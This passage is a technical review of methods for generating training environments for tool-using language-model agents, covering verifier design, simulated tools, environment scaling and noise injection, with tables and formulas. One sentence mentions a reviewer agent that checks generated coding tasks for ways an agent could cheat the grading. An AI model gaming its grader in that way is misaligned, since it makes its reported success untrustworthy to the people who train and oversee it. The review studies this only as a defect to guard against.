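The 95 percent figure measures whether the code runs, and a tool that runs can still return the wrong fare. Training on this scale also needs a lot of hardware. Up to 32,000 environments ran at once on about 400 machines.

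### How careless expansion penalizes correct solutions

The rule in the sixth step protects the training signal. Suppose the task is to move reservation R17 to the 9 a.m. flight. The original chain looks up the reservation, searches for flights and calls a tool named "change_flight". The chain works because the database contains R17 and the flights.

A poorly designed pipeline now adds two more tools to make the environment harder. "get_ticket" finds the ticket for a reservation, and "exchange_ticket" moves that ticket to another flight. Exchanging the ticket is an equally correct way to do the task, but the pipeline never created a ticket for R17. An agent that tries this gets a "ticket not found" error, the reservation stays on the old flight, and the verifier gives the agent a 0.

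If four of eight rollouts change the flight directly and the other four try to exchange the ticket and then give up, GRPO gives the first four an advantage of 1 and the others −1. The agent learns to avoid exchanging the ticket, even though that would work in a real system. Under LongCat's rule, the pipeline could add "exchange_ticket" only after adding "get_ticket" and creating a ticket for R17.

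The original chain of tools can also be faulty. *EnvFactory* (2026) notes that many pipelines choose tools by a random walk through the dependency graph, which often fails when a tool needs outputs from several others. For example, the walk may reach a payment tool after including the tool that looks up the price but not the one that looks up the customer's card. EnvFactory's sampler adds the missing prerequisite tools before it selects such a tool.

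A strict verifier can reject correct solutions even when the database is complete. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) describes a pipeline that checks both the database state and whether the sequence of tool calls exactly matches the reference. Song and colleagues object that many tasks have more than one valid sequence. In the example, requiring an exact match with the original chain would fail every agent that exchanged the ticket.

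### Other pipelines for executable environments

EnvScaler begins with existing collections of tool-use tasks. A language model infers what environment each task would need, and the pipeline removes near-duplicates and writes each remaining environment as a Python program. One model then tests each environment with 100 calls, some deliberately invalid, while another inspects the code and the results. The pipeline discards an environment if fewer than 85 percent of the calls behave as expected.

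An environment can still pass that threshold if up to 15 percent of its test calls go wrong, which is enough to spoil many longer rollouts. Most of the 191 environments that passed may have much lower error rates.

EnvScaler's verifier is a set of small functions that check the final state, and the reward is the share of them that pass. Partial credit gives the agent a training signal on hard tasks. It also rewards incomplete work, so an agent that books the right flight but charges for the wrong number of bags might still get a reward of 0.75.

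*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, takes its themes from real tool servers, tool documentation and companies' product specifications. A research agent searches the web for data to fill the databases, so less of their content is invented. A coding agent writes the tools and their unit tests, and the pipeline keeps a tool if its code runs and it passes more than half of its tests. Tests sometimes fail because the test itself is wrong, but this rule can also let through tools with serious bugs. Dong and colleagues later required tools in their own environments to pass every test.

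For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an agent built 1,827 environments, each designed around a task. If the existing tools were not enough to solve the task, the agent added more. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes further checks for coding tasks, in which several agents attempt each task and another agent reviews their attempts together with the environment. The reviewer looks for factual errors, mismatches between the task and its grading, and ways to cheat. Because the agents may take different routes, this review could catch faults that a single reference solution would miss.

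| Pipeline | Environments | Tools in each | Basis for checking a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* | Over 10,000 | At least 20 | A working tool chain and a rubric |
| *Agent-World* | 1,978 | About 10 on average | Answers from executed tool calls, and rubrics |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 1,827 | As many as the task needs | A generated solution |
| Song and colleagues | 191 | About 19 on average | Code that checks the final state |
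| Szot and colleagues | 64 apps | About 164 on average | Code that checks the final state, and a solution program |

The counts in the table are not comparable. Each LongCat environment comes with one task, and many environments draw on the same domain's tools. Each EnvScaler environment is a separate program with about 37 task scenarios. EnvScaler would have roughly 7,000 environments if counted LongCat's way.

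The clearest results come from Song and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples from 140 environments and raised its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 28.9 to 37.0 percent. Reinforcement learning in the other 51 environments then raised it to 41.9 percent. On τ-bench, the score rose from 38.2 to 41.4 after fine-tuning and to 44.8 after reinforcement learning. They attribute the smaller gain to τ-bench's complicated rules.

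The other pipelines' results depend on more than the generated environments. LongCat scored 88.2 percent on τ²-Bench and 29.3 percent on VitaBench, but many parts of its training contributed to those scores. *Agent-World* reports that its 8B and 14B models outperformed strong proprietary models across 23 benchmarks, but their training also included new tasks generated to target each agent's weaknesses.

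Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. In a table of published BFCL results, Szot and colleagues list Qwen3-8B at 41.3 percent before training and 51.9 percent after training with EnvScaler. Song and colleagues' own figures are both about 10 points lower. That difference is larger than the gaps between most methods in the table.

### Environments simulated by a language model

In an executable environment, code computes each tool's response. A language model can write the response instead, so nobody has to build the tools or the database. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) describe one version of this approach, called Simia, in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. To train an agent with reinforcement learning, they gave OpenAI's o4-mini the tool descriptions, an example run and the conversation so far. o4-mini wrote every tool response and, at the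 end, decided whether the agent had succeeded.

A simulator can invent feedback when its prompt lacks the data an agent requests. In one example, an agent looks up an airline customer whose record is missing from the simulator's prompt. The simulator takes what it can from her reservation and fills in other fields with plausible data. The finished record includes an address, a date of birth and a regular membership.

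Details the simulator invents can change the right answer. For example, if the membership level sets the number of free bags and the simulator invents "regular" in one rollout and "gold" in another, the two rollouts need different bookings. GRPO would then compare attempts at two different tasks. A database avoids this problem because it returns the same record each time.

Executable environments cost more to build than simulated ones but little to run. Song and colleagues spent about $1.02 on each environment, three quarters of it on the test calls, and about $0.06 on each scenario. At those rates, 191 environments and 7,000 scenarios would cost about $640. Simulated environments take almost no work to build, but every tool response requires a call to a language model. Li and colleagues used 16 rollouts per task and up to 40 rounds per rollout, so a task could need 640 simulated responses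 each time it was used in training.

Li and colleagues compared reinforcement learning in real and simulated versions of OfficeBench, a suite of tasks that use office software. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's success rates in percent.

| Training | Tasks with two apps | Tasks with three apps |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Plus reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
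| Plus reinforcement learning in the simulated environment | 64.7 | 34.5 |

The researchers think the simulator helped by giving more detailed feedback. For example, when a meeting could not go ahead, the real software returned a fixed error message, while the simulator gave the reason, which was an overlap with a lunch break. The advantage is small. If the two test sets contain 51 and 55 tasks, which would fit other scores in the paper, it amounts to about two tasks on the first and three on the second.

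They also fine-tuned models on equal numbers of simulated and real examples. The simulated examples worked about as well as the real ones on two suites and better on τ²-Bench. However, GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote the simulated examples, and the real ones for τ²-Bench came from an earlier dataset, so example quality may explain some of the difference.

The effect on repeated success was mixed. A 32B model fine-tuned on simulated examples nearly matched the open model xLAM-2-70B on τ²-Bench's retail tasks, with 61.7 percent average success against 63.2, but its pass^3 was much lower, at 38.6 percent against 46.5. On airline tasks, the fine-tuned model scored higher on both measures, with a pass^3 of 46.0 percent against 34.0.

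Dong and colleagues group Simia with a system by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, but the two do different jobs. GenEnv's simulator writes whole tasks with answer checks and does not predict tool responses. It also learns during training. If the agent solves a share $\hat{p}$ of a batch of tasks, the simulator receives the reward

$$R_{\text{env}} = \exp\left(-\beta(\hat{p}-0.5)^2\right)$$

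where $\beta$ controls how sharply the reward falls as $\hat{p}$ moves away from one half. The simulator therefore learns to write tasks that the agent solves about half the time.

GenEnv's 7B agent scored 54.5 percent on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, compared with 14.2 percent for the original model. It scored 41.8 percent on BFCL, compared with 7.0 percent. Both scores are for single steps or turns, so they don't measure how often the agent would finish a whole task. The agent also trained on an ordinary dataset, which may explain part of the gain. In a closer comparison, GenEnv scored 12.3 percent higher than a version whose simulator wrote new tasks but did not learn. It also reached a validation score of 0.458, compared with 0.438 for training on 3.3 times as much synthetic data from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

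Szot and colleagues report large differences among methods that rely on simulated tool responses. On AppWorld's harder tasks, a 9B model scored 26.4 percent before training. Two older simulation methods lowered its score to 12.4 and 15.7 percent, but a newer one, SimSAT, raised it to 65.4 percent, which shows that simulation can produce useful training data. The researchers' own executable environments raised the score to 77.0 percent. However, the comparison did not control for the amount of training data, so it remains open whether executable environments are better with equal resources.

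### Whether more environments help

Adding environments usually adds training examples as well, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helped. Szot and colleagues separated them by varying four quantities:

- $A$, the number of apps, each with its own tools;
- $T$, the number of tasks per app;
- $S$, the number of starting databases for each task;
- $D$, the amount of data in each database, most of it irrelevant to the task.

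The total number of training tasks is $N = A \cdot T \cdot S$. A strong model supplied one successful solution for each task, and the researchers fine-tuned 849 smaller models on different subsets. They measured average success on AppWorld and on four newly generated apps.

The best number of apps depended on the total number of tasks. For a 9B model, 8 apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks. With 4,096 or more tasks, 64 apps were clearly better. The researchers suggest that an agent with few examples learns more by concentrating on a small set of tools. Similarly, one database per task worked best for small totals, and four per task worked best for totals above 4,096.

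To predict a model's score, the researchers fitted the formula

$$\hat{P} = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A \cdot S \cdot D)\big)\ \sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and the other constants come from the data. The first factor sets a ceiling, and the second describes how closely the model approaches it as the number of tasks per app grows. On the largest training runs, which the researchers left out of the fitting, the average error was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only the total number of tasks had an error of 0.17.

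According to this formula, each additional app helps less as the number of apps grows. Every doubling adds the same amount, $c_A$, inside the first $\sigma$, but going from 8 to 16 apps takes 8 new apps, while going from 32 to 64 takes 32. Doubling the apps, the databases or the data in each database also has the same effect in the formula, so it can't be used to decide which is most worth doubling.

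The researchers then compared two mixtures of 32,768 tasks each. The narrow mixture had 32 apps, 1,024 tasks per app and one database per task. The broad one had 64 apps, 128 tasks per app, four databases per task and more irrelevant data. The table shows success rates in percent without this training, with the narrow mixture and with the broad mixture. ASTRA-Bench tests personal-assistant tasks.

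| Model | AppWorld, harder tasks | BFCL, multi-turn | ASTRA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 14.7 / 38.4 / 45.0 | 27.3 / 44.9 / 48.8 | 57.4 / 71.1 / 72.3 |
| 9B | 26.4 / 53.0 / 56.2 | 39.3 / 47.5 / 49.9 | 71.8 / 74.2 / 75.5 |
| 27B | 61.5 / 73.8 / 74.1 | 54.4 / 59.6 / 61.5 | 80.2 / 77.3 / 79.3 |

The broad mixture did better in every case, by 0.3 to 6.6 points, but most of the improvement usually came from training on generated tasks, whichever mixture was used. On ASTRA-Bench, the largest model scored lower after training on either mixture. The mixtures differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of apps. All these results come from supervised fine-tuning on one pipeline's data, and reinforcement learning may give different results.

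Song and colleagues also found diminishing returns from adding environments, with Qwen3-4B improving most between 0 and 20 environments and more slowly from 20 to 140. The researchers took subsets of environments from one dataset, so fewer environments probably meant fewer examples too. In a separate test, the half of the environments most similar to BFCL's helped about as much as the least similar half, which suggests the model learned general tool-use skills as well as particular domains.

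*ScaleEnv* (Tu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) generates executable environments from scratch. Szot and colleagues report that they varied the number of domains while keeping the number of tasks fixed, and that they also found more tools helped.

### More environments without more kinds of variation

A large set of environments can leave out a common fault, just as randomization ranges can. If none of the environments produces a timeout, the agent gets no practice with timeouts, however many environments it trains in.

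According to Dong and colleagues, this is the usual situation. Song and colleagues acknowledge that EnvScaler does not simulate delays, network problems or the error patterns of real systems. Agents do meet errors in clean environments, for instance when they try to delete a file that doesn't exist. Those errors require the agent to change its call, whereas after a timeout it may need to repeat the same call.

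EnvScaler's results on BFCL show the effect of leaving a condition out of training. Some BFCL tasks begin without a tool the agent needs, and EnvScaler's fine-tuning examples included no such cases. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score on ordinary tasks from 32.0 to 47.0 percent, but its score on missing-tool tasks went from 33.5 to 33.0. On tasks where the request lacked a detail, training on complete requests raised the score only from 22.0 to 23.5. The score reached 30.5 after training on conversations in which a simulated user gradually revealed information.

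The pattern does not always hold. Qwen3-4B's score on missing-tool tasks rose from 20 to 24 percent with fine-tuning and to 34 percent after reinforcement learning. An agent may therefore get better at handling a condition without practicing it directly, but developers cannot count on this improvement.

The amount of data in an environment can also vary while the tools stay the same. *ProgAgent* (2026) gives each task four versions with increasing amounts of data. Each tool call returns a limited amount, so larger versions need more calls. In one harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass@8 fell from 0.95 on the smallest version to 0.42 on the largest, but it stayed above 0.87 in two others. A training set could include thousands of small databases without exposing this weakness.

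Developers can add missing faults to existing environments by altering the tools' responses, as Meituan did when it added noise to LongCat's training.

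## Adding tool failures and unclear instructions to training

Noise injection adds faults, misleading outputs or unclear requests to an otherwise clean training environment. Developers do not have to build new tools or databases, because the training software only changes what the agent receives. A booking agent that has never seen a reservation lookup fail can practise handling failed lookups in the same airline environment. The main difficulty is choosing how much noise to add. The agent learns nothing about faults if there is too little, but too much makes it fail so often that it gets few useful rewards.

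### How NoisyAgent works

Chen and colleagues developed NoisyAgent, a method that adds user and tool noise to automatically generated environments in which users are clear and tools are stable. User requests can be ambiguous, inconsistent or padded with redundant information, and an appendix also includes out-of-scope requests. Tools can fail or return incomplete, misleading or redundant outputs.

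Training then works as follows.

1. The training system picks a task and starts many rollouts of it in parallel. The paper's main text gives 64 per task and its appendix gives 32.
2. It makes some of these rollouts noisy and leaves the others clean. The noisy share starts at zero and never exceeds half.
3. In the noisy rollouts, a language model (Qwen2.5-72B) changes how the simulated user behaves before the task starts, or alters some of the tools' responses along the way.
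4. Another model grades every rollout against the task's rubric.
5. The algorithm calculates advantages separately for the clean and noisy rollouts, then updates the weights using both.
6. The system compares the two success rates. If they are close enough, it makes the noise harder and more common.

The researchers keep the task's goal unchanged when they add user noise, so that the rubric still describes the right outcome. Tool noise can make a task impossible. If every lookup lists three bags on a booking that has one, an agent with no other source will enter the wrong number however carefully it works. When Dong and colleagues add tool errors to their generated environments, they keep a noisy task only if the agent has a verifiable way to recover. They also balance the eight families of errors from their survey so that agents get enough practice with the rare ones.

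### When to add more noise

The schedule in the last step depends on the gap between the clean and noisy success rates on the same tasks:

$$\Delta = \hat{p}_{\text{clean}} - \hat{p}_{\text{noisy}}$$

When $\Delta$ for a type of noise falls below 0.05, the system treats the agent as having adapted to it. It then raises the share of noisy rollouts and makes the noise harder, with more frequent tool faults or more awkward users. For example, if the agent succeeds in 60 percent of clean rollouts and 50 percent of noisy ones, the noise stays the same. Once the noisy rate reaches 56 percent, the noise increases.

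As in the Procgen games, a small gap can also mean that the agent is weak. An agent that succeeds in 6 percent of clean rollouts and 2 percent of noisy ones has a gap of only 0.04, even though the noise eliminates two thirds of its successes. In the paper's tests, the untrained Qwen3-8B model had a gap below 0.05 in four of the six task domains. In online travel, it scored 1.75 percent without noise and 0.75 percent with it. The noise in the tests may have differed in strength from the noise in training, so the schedule may not have moved too early during training. A developer could avoid the problem by also requiring a minimum success rate in the noisy rollouts.

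The gap is also hard to measure accurately. With the settings in the appendix, each batch has 16 tasks with 32 rollouts each, so at most 256 rollouts are noisy. If about half the rollouts succeed, the standard error of the gap can be as high as 4 percentage points, nearly as large as the threshold of 5. A schedule that relied on one batch could therefore add noise because of chance. Averaging over several batches would make this less likely, but the schedule would react more slowly.

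### Separate or pooled comparisons

When some rollouts of a task have faulty tools, GRPO can compare all of them together or keep the clean and noisy ones apart. Chen and colleagues keep them apart:

$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{clean}} = \frac{r_i-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \hat{A}_j^{\text{noisy}} = \frac{r_j-\mu_{\text{noisy}}}{\sigma_{\text{noisy}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in each group. The researchers want to prevent either group from dominating the update.

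Suppose a booking task has four clean rollouts with rewards 1, 1, 1, 0 and four noisy ones with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The eight rewards pooled have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every success gets an advantage of +1 and every failure gets −1. If the clean and noisy rollouts are grouped separately, each group has a standard deviation of 0.433, but the means are 0.75 for clean and 0.25 for noisy. The noisy success then gets +1.73 and each clean success gets +0.58. The table also shows what happens if all four noisy rollouts fail.

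| Noisy successes | Comparison | Clean success | Clean failure | Noisy success | Noisy failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | Pooled | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 of 4 | Separate | +0.58 | −1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 of 4 | Pooled | +1.29 | −0.77 | None | −0.77 |
| 0 of 4 | Separate | +0.58 | −1.73 | None | 0 |

In the pooled example with one noisy success, the advantages of the noisy rollouts add up to −2. The update therefore discourages much of what the agent did in them, even though the faults may have caused the failures. Most of this effect averages out over many updates, but it makes each update less accurate. Grouping the noisy rollouts separately removes the effect, because the advantages within each group always add up to zero.

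Grouping clean and noisy rollouts separately also gives more weight to rare successes under noise. If 12 of 16 clean rollouts succeed but only one of 16 noisy ones does, the noisy success gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1.21 if the rollouts are pooled. The extra weight helps if the agent succeeded by retrying a failed lookup, but it is less useful if the agent was lucky and the fault affected a call that didn't matter. Comparisons within the noisy group are still not entirely fair, because its rollouts can have different faults.

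Dong and colleagues pool the rewards of clean and noisy rollouts in the reinforcement-learning stage of their method, Agent-Reflex. They want the agent to learn from real failures without comparing the noisy rollouts only with each other. Each group is mostly clean, and separate comparisons work poorly when there are so few noisy rollouts. A single noisy rollout would always have an advantage of zero. Two would both have an advantage of zero if their rewards were equal, or +1 and −1 if they differed.

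When every noisy rollout fails, neither method has a successful one to reinforce. Pooling discourages everything the agent did in those rollouts, including sensible retries. With separate groups, the agent learns nothing from them, and Chen and colleagues drop groups whose rewards are all the same. Dropping them is safer if the noise made the task impossible, but the penalty from pooling could be useful if the agent gave up after the first error.

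Neither paper's component tests compare pooled and separate advantages, and the methods' overall scores cannot show which is better. On AgentNoiseBench, which adds noise to τ²-Bench and VitaBench, Agent-Reflex scores 45.9 percent on the τ² tasks and 12.3 percent on the VitaBench tasks, averaged over tool and user noise. Dong and colleagues list NoisyAgent at 37.6 and 14.2 percent. However, Agent-Reflex also includes fine-tuning on examples of recovery. The NoisyAgent figures match the averages in its own paper, so Dong and colleagues probably copied them from there, and the tests may not have been equally hard. The untrained Qwen3-8B model averaged 7.0 percent on the noisy VitaBench tasks in NoisyAgent's paper but only 4.4 percent in Dong and colleagues' tests.

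### Performance with and without noise

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with NoisyAgent and with three ordinary reinforcement-learning methods. NoisyAgent builds on one of the three, a GRPO variant called GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), so GSPO in clean environments is the closest comparison. The tests cover three domains from τ²-Bench and three from VitaBench, with four runs per task. The table shows the average success rate over the six domains, and the last column is the noisy score divided by the clean score.

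| Model | Training | Clean | Noisy | Share kept under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3% | 14.9% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSPO, clean only | 28.6% | 22.1% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | NoisyAgent | 29.9% | 25.9% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7% | 21.5% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | GSPO, clean only | 35.9% | 27.5% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | NoisyAgent | 37.7% | 32.1% | 85% |

Ordinary training included no noise but still improved the noisy scores. The 8B model's clean and noisy scores both rose by about half, so the share of its clean score that it kept under noise stayed about the same. The researchers argue that the gains from ordinary training shrink substantially under noise, which is true in percentage points (the 8B model gained 9.3 on clean tasks and 7.2 on noisy ones) but not in relative terms.

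NoisyAgent raised the share of the clean score that both models kept under noisy conditions by about nine percentage points. The clean and noisy scores both rose, so the increase was not caused by a drop in the clean score.

NoisyAgent helped more with food delivery than with in-store services. On noisy food-delivery tasks, the 8B model scored 16.0 percent with GSPO and 21.5 percent with NoisyAgent, and the share kept rose from 75 to 97 percent. On noisy in-store tasks, the score rose from 15.0 to 16.25 percent and the share kept from 65 to 68 percent.

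NoisyAgent also did slightly better than GSPO without noise, in every domain and for both models. The average gain was 1.3 points for the 8B model and 1.8 for the 32B model. The researchers suggest that noise works like a harder version of the task and teaches the agent to resolve ambiguity and recover from errors.

The evidence for this gain in clean environments is weaker. The 8B model gained 2.5 points on the 50 airline tasks, or five more successes in 200 runs. Its six domain scores also come from one trained model, so a lucky training run could raise all of them.

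### How the agent's behaviour changed

On retail tasks, noise roughly doubled the untrained 8B model's tool calls, from 7.1 to 13.9 per task. GSPO training barely reduced the number of calls under noise, to 13.7, while NoisyAgent training reduced it to 11.4. The NoisyAgent model also wrote longer messages, using 4,248 output tokens under noise compared with 2,180 for GSPO. Its messages were about twice as long in clean environments too, so a company that pays for each token would pay more even when its tools work.

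In one retail example, a customer asks to return a keyboard and a mouse from two separate orders, and the tools sometimes produce errors or corrupted fields. The untrained model identifies the customer, finds both orders and gets her confirmation, but then starts recommending desk lamps and never submits the returns. The NoisyAgent model submits both returns after she confirms.

Chen and colleagues looked at 23 retail tasks that the NoisyAgent model completed under noise and the untrained model did not. In 78 percent of them, the untrained model gathered all the necessary information but failed to take the final action. The researchers conclude that noise mainly interferes with the step from understanding to action. The comparison doesn't show that training with noise was necessary to fix this, because ordinary training also raised the noisy retail score, from 24.1 to 31.8 percent. Comparing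 the NoisyAgent and GSPO models on these 23 tasks would be more informative.

### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and tested the 8B model on delivery tasks.

| Training | Noisy | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Noise of fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
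| No training | 11.75% | 13.75% |

Putting noise in every rollout removed most of the benefit of training. The model scored 13.25 percent on noisy tasks, worse than the model trained without noise and only slightly better than the untrained one. A developer who adds faults to every rollout may therefore end up with a less robust agent than one trained without them.

Clean rollouts give the agent easier attempts to learn from, but the schedule also uses them to calculate the gap and cannot work as the paper describes without them. The drop could therefore come from the lack of easier attempts, from badly timed noise, or from both. Testing versions with noise in 60, 70 and 80 percent of rollouts, all on the same fixed timetable, would help separate these causes.

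The schedule seems to matter much less. Training with noise of fixed difficulty gave a noisy score of 20.00 percent, four points above training without noise. The scores are consistent with 100 tasks run four times each, so the full method's advantage over fixed difficulty is about six successes in 400 runs, which could easily be chance. For a developer with limited time, mixing clean and noisy rollouts is probably a higher priority than tuning the schedule.

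The published tests do not include training on user noise alone or tool noise alone, so it is unclear which type produced the gains. They also cover only the delivery domain, where, for the 8B model, NoisyAgent's advantage over GSPO under noise was as large as in any other domain. Individual parts of the method could matter less in the in-store domain, where the full method added little.

Meituan, where several of NoisyAgent's researchers work, has also trained a much larger model with noise. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes adding several types and levels of noise to the model's generated environments and gradually making the noise more complex during training. The company credits this with substantially better performance under imperfect conditions, but the model's overall benchmark scores do not isolate the effect of the noise.

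### When tool failures harm training

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that frequent tool failures can make training worse. They used TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency where an agent searches for flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions and then writes an itinerary. A plan succeeds only if it follows every commonsense rule, such as not repeating a restaurant, and meets all the customer's requirements, such as the budget.

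The researchers first fine-tuned a 3B model on successful examples, then trained it with GRPO on about 1,000 generated requests. During GRPO training, each tool call had a fixed chance of returning an error message instead of its result. They varied this chance from 0 to 10 percent and tested the trained models without these errors.

Failure rates up to 5 percent made little difference to the final success rate. At 10 percent, training was slower and less stable, and the model did noticeably worse on every measure. Wu and colleagues suggest that the failures stopped the agent from completing enough plans, so it received too few useful rewards.

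A 10 percent failure rate per tool call affects most rollouts. The successful examples used for fine-tuning had an average of 9.2 tool calls. If the agent made about that many calls during reinforcement learning and the failures were independent, about 38 percent of rollouts (three in a group of eight) would contain at least one error at the 5 percent rate, and about 62 percent (five in eight) would at the 10 percent rate. GRPO compares all eight rollouts, so part of each rollout's advantage depends on which ones happened to avoid errors.

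The errors may also have been harder to recover from than their rate suggests. A second call to the same tool would usually have worked, and the agent was allowed 60 calls. But the error message read only that the tool was "not available", without indicating that the problem was temporary. The published task prompt also includes an instruction to treat all tool outputs as authoritative and complete, so an agent that follows it has a reason to give up on the hotel search instead of retrying.

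### Whether the two results conflict

The TravelPlanner result seems to contradict NoisyAgent's small gains in clean environments, but the two experiments used noise very differently.

| | NoisyAgent | TravelPlanner experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Noise over time | Starts at zero and increases | Constant rate |
| Rollouts with noise | At most half | About 38% at the 5% rate, 62% at the 10% rate |
| Kinds of noise | Several kinds from users and tools | One error message |
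| Advantages | Separate for clean and noisy rollouts | All rollouts together |
| Model size | 8B and 32B | 3B |
| Test conditions | Clean and noisy | Clean only |

The TravelPlanner training at the 10 percent rate is closer to the version of NoisyAgent with noise in every rollout than to the full NoisyAgent method. Both of these training setups lowered performance in clean tests. NoisyAgent scored 14.75 percent in clean tests when trained with noise in every rollout and 21.25 percent when trained with none. The results of both papers indicate that poorly controlled noise can damage training. The papers also used different models, tasks and faults, so comparing them does not show which difference in design matters most.

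Wu and colleagues did not test their models with failing tools, so their experiment doesn't show whether the noise in training made the agent more robust. The model trained with 10 percent failures may have been worse when everything worked and better when something broke, which could be a worthwhile tradeoff for a company with unreliable systems. Testing at several failure rates would show at which rates, if any, it does better than the model trained without failures.

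The 5 percent figure is also a poor general limit for developers, because longer tasks give failures more chances to occur. In a task with 50 tool calls, a failure rate of 1 percent per call affects roughly the same share of rollouts as 5 percent does in the TravelPlanner tasks. The share of rollouts that contain an error and how often the agent can recover are probably better guides than the rate per call.

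### How much the noisy tests show

NoisyAgent trains agents on largely the same kinds of unclear requests and faulty tool outputs that AgentNoiseBench uses to test them. Higher scores on this test show that the agent got better at handling familiar kinds of noise, but they are much weaker evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar problem, such as a tool that switches from dollars to cents. A stricter experiment would leave one kind of noise out of training and test the agent on it.

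Eight of the 12 people who wrote AgentNoiseBench, the test suite, are among the 12 who developed NoisyAgent, the training method. The same group's ideas about which faults matter therefore shaped both the training and the test, though this doesn't make the results wrong. Agent-Reflex is only a partly independent comparison, since one of its authors, Tat-Seng Chua, worked on both of the other projects.

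The training and test tasks may also overlap. The main text of NoisyAgent's paper describes training tasks from generated environments, but its appendix refers to training on tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, which the researchers also used for testing. At a minimum, the agents trained in the same domains as the tests. If the training set included some of the test tasks, the reported improvement over the untrained model would be inflated. The comparison with GSPO would be less affected, provided both methods trained on the same tasks.

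During training, Qwen2.5-72B played the user and a trained Qwen3-32B model graded the rollouts. In the final tests, GPT-4.1 played the user and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, so the improvement isn't just an adaptation to one simulated user or one grader.

Chen and colleagues report average success and pass@4, but not pass^4. Their figures do set limits on it. If $a$ is the average success rate and $q$ is pass@4, then every task solved at least once contributes at least one success, and

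$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}4 \leq \frac{4a-q}{3}$$

On noisy retail tasks, the 8B model trained with NoisyAgent averages 36.4 percent with a pass@4 of 61.4 percent, so its pass^4 is at most 28 percent. The model trained with GSPO averages 31.8 percent with a pass@4 of 54.4 percent, so its pass^4 is at most 24 percent. Either pass^4 could be zero, because both models could have reached these averages without solving any task all four times. NoisyAgent's pass^4 could therefore be higher or lower than GSPO's.

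Dividing the average by pass@4 gives the average success rate on tasks that the agent solved at least once, which is a rough measure of consistency. Over all six noisy domains, this rate is 62 percent for NoisyAgent and 61 percent for GSPO with the 8B model, and 66 and 63 percent with the 32B model. Most of the improvement under noise therefore came from solving more tasks at least once, with little change in how often the agent repeated a success. However, the extra tasks may be harder, which could hide better consistency on the others. The researchers could settle this by counting the successes on each task in the four runs they already have.

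## Selecting hard conditions and optimizing for the worst cases

Randomization and noise injection change the conditions an agent trains in, but training usually still maximizes average success across them. An average can hide poor performance in a rare condition. Suppose a reservation system works normally in 90 percent of cases and is overloaded in the other 10 percent. One booking agent succeeds 95 percent of the time when the system works normally and 30 percent of the time when it is overloaded. Another succeeds 90 percent and 75 percent of the time, respectively. Both average 88.5 percent, so training for average success doesn't favor either.

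### Alternatives to the average

The worst-case criterion uses only the lowest success rate under any condition, which is 0.30 for the specialist and 0.75 for the all-rounder.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score over the worst share $\alpha$ of conditions. With $\alpha$ at 20 percent, that share is split evenly between the overloaded system and the normal one, so the specialist's CVaR is (0.30 + 0.95)/2 = 0.625 and the all-rounder's is 0.825. CVaR equals the ordinary average when $\alpha$ is 100 percent and approaches the worst-case score as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

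Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result under the same condition:

$$\text{Regret}(\theta; c) = \max_{\theta'} J(\theta'; c) - J(\theta; c)$$

The minimax-regret criterion selects the agent whose largest regret is smallest. If the best possible success rates are 0.96 normally and 0.80 under overload, the specialist's regrets are 0.01 and 0.50, and the all-rounder's are 0.06 and 0.05.

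| Criterion | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| Worst case | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| CVaR, worst 20 percent | 0.625 | 0.825 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The worst-case criterion has a long history in operations research. Iyengar (2005) wanted to make planning less sensitive to errors in the assumed transition probabilities. In a robust Markov decision process, each state and action has a set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of possible transition probabilities, and the planner assumes the worst of them:

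$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

This step-by-step calculation relies on rectangularity, the property that the worst probabilities can be chosen separately for each state and action. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) reports that the robust calculation has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one.

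That result applies to problems with a finite number of states and actions that a program can enumerate. A language agent's state includes the whole conversation, so its developers have to estimate the worst case from sampled rollouts. Rectangularity can also make planning too pessimistic. If either the booking server or the payment server can be overloaded, but never both, a planner that treats them separately prepares for both being overloaded at once.

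### Impossible conditions

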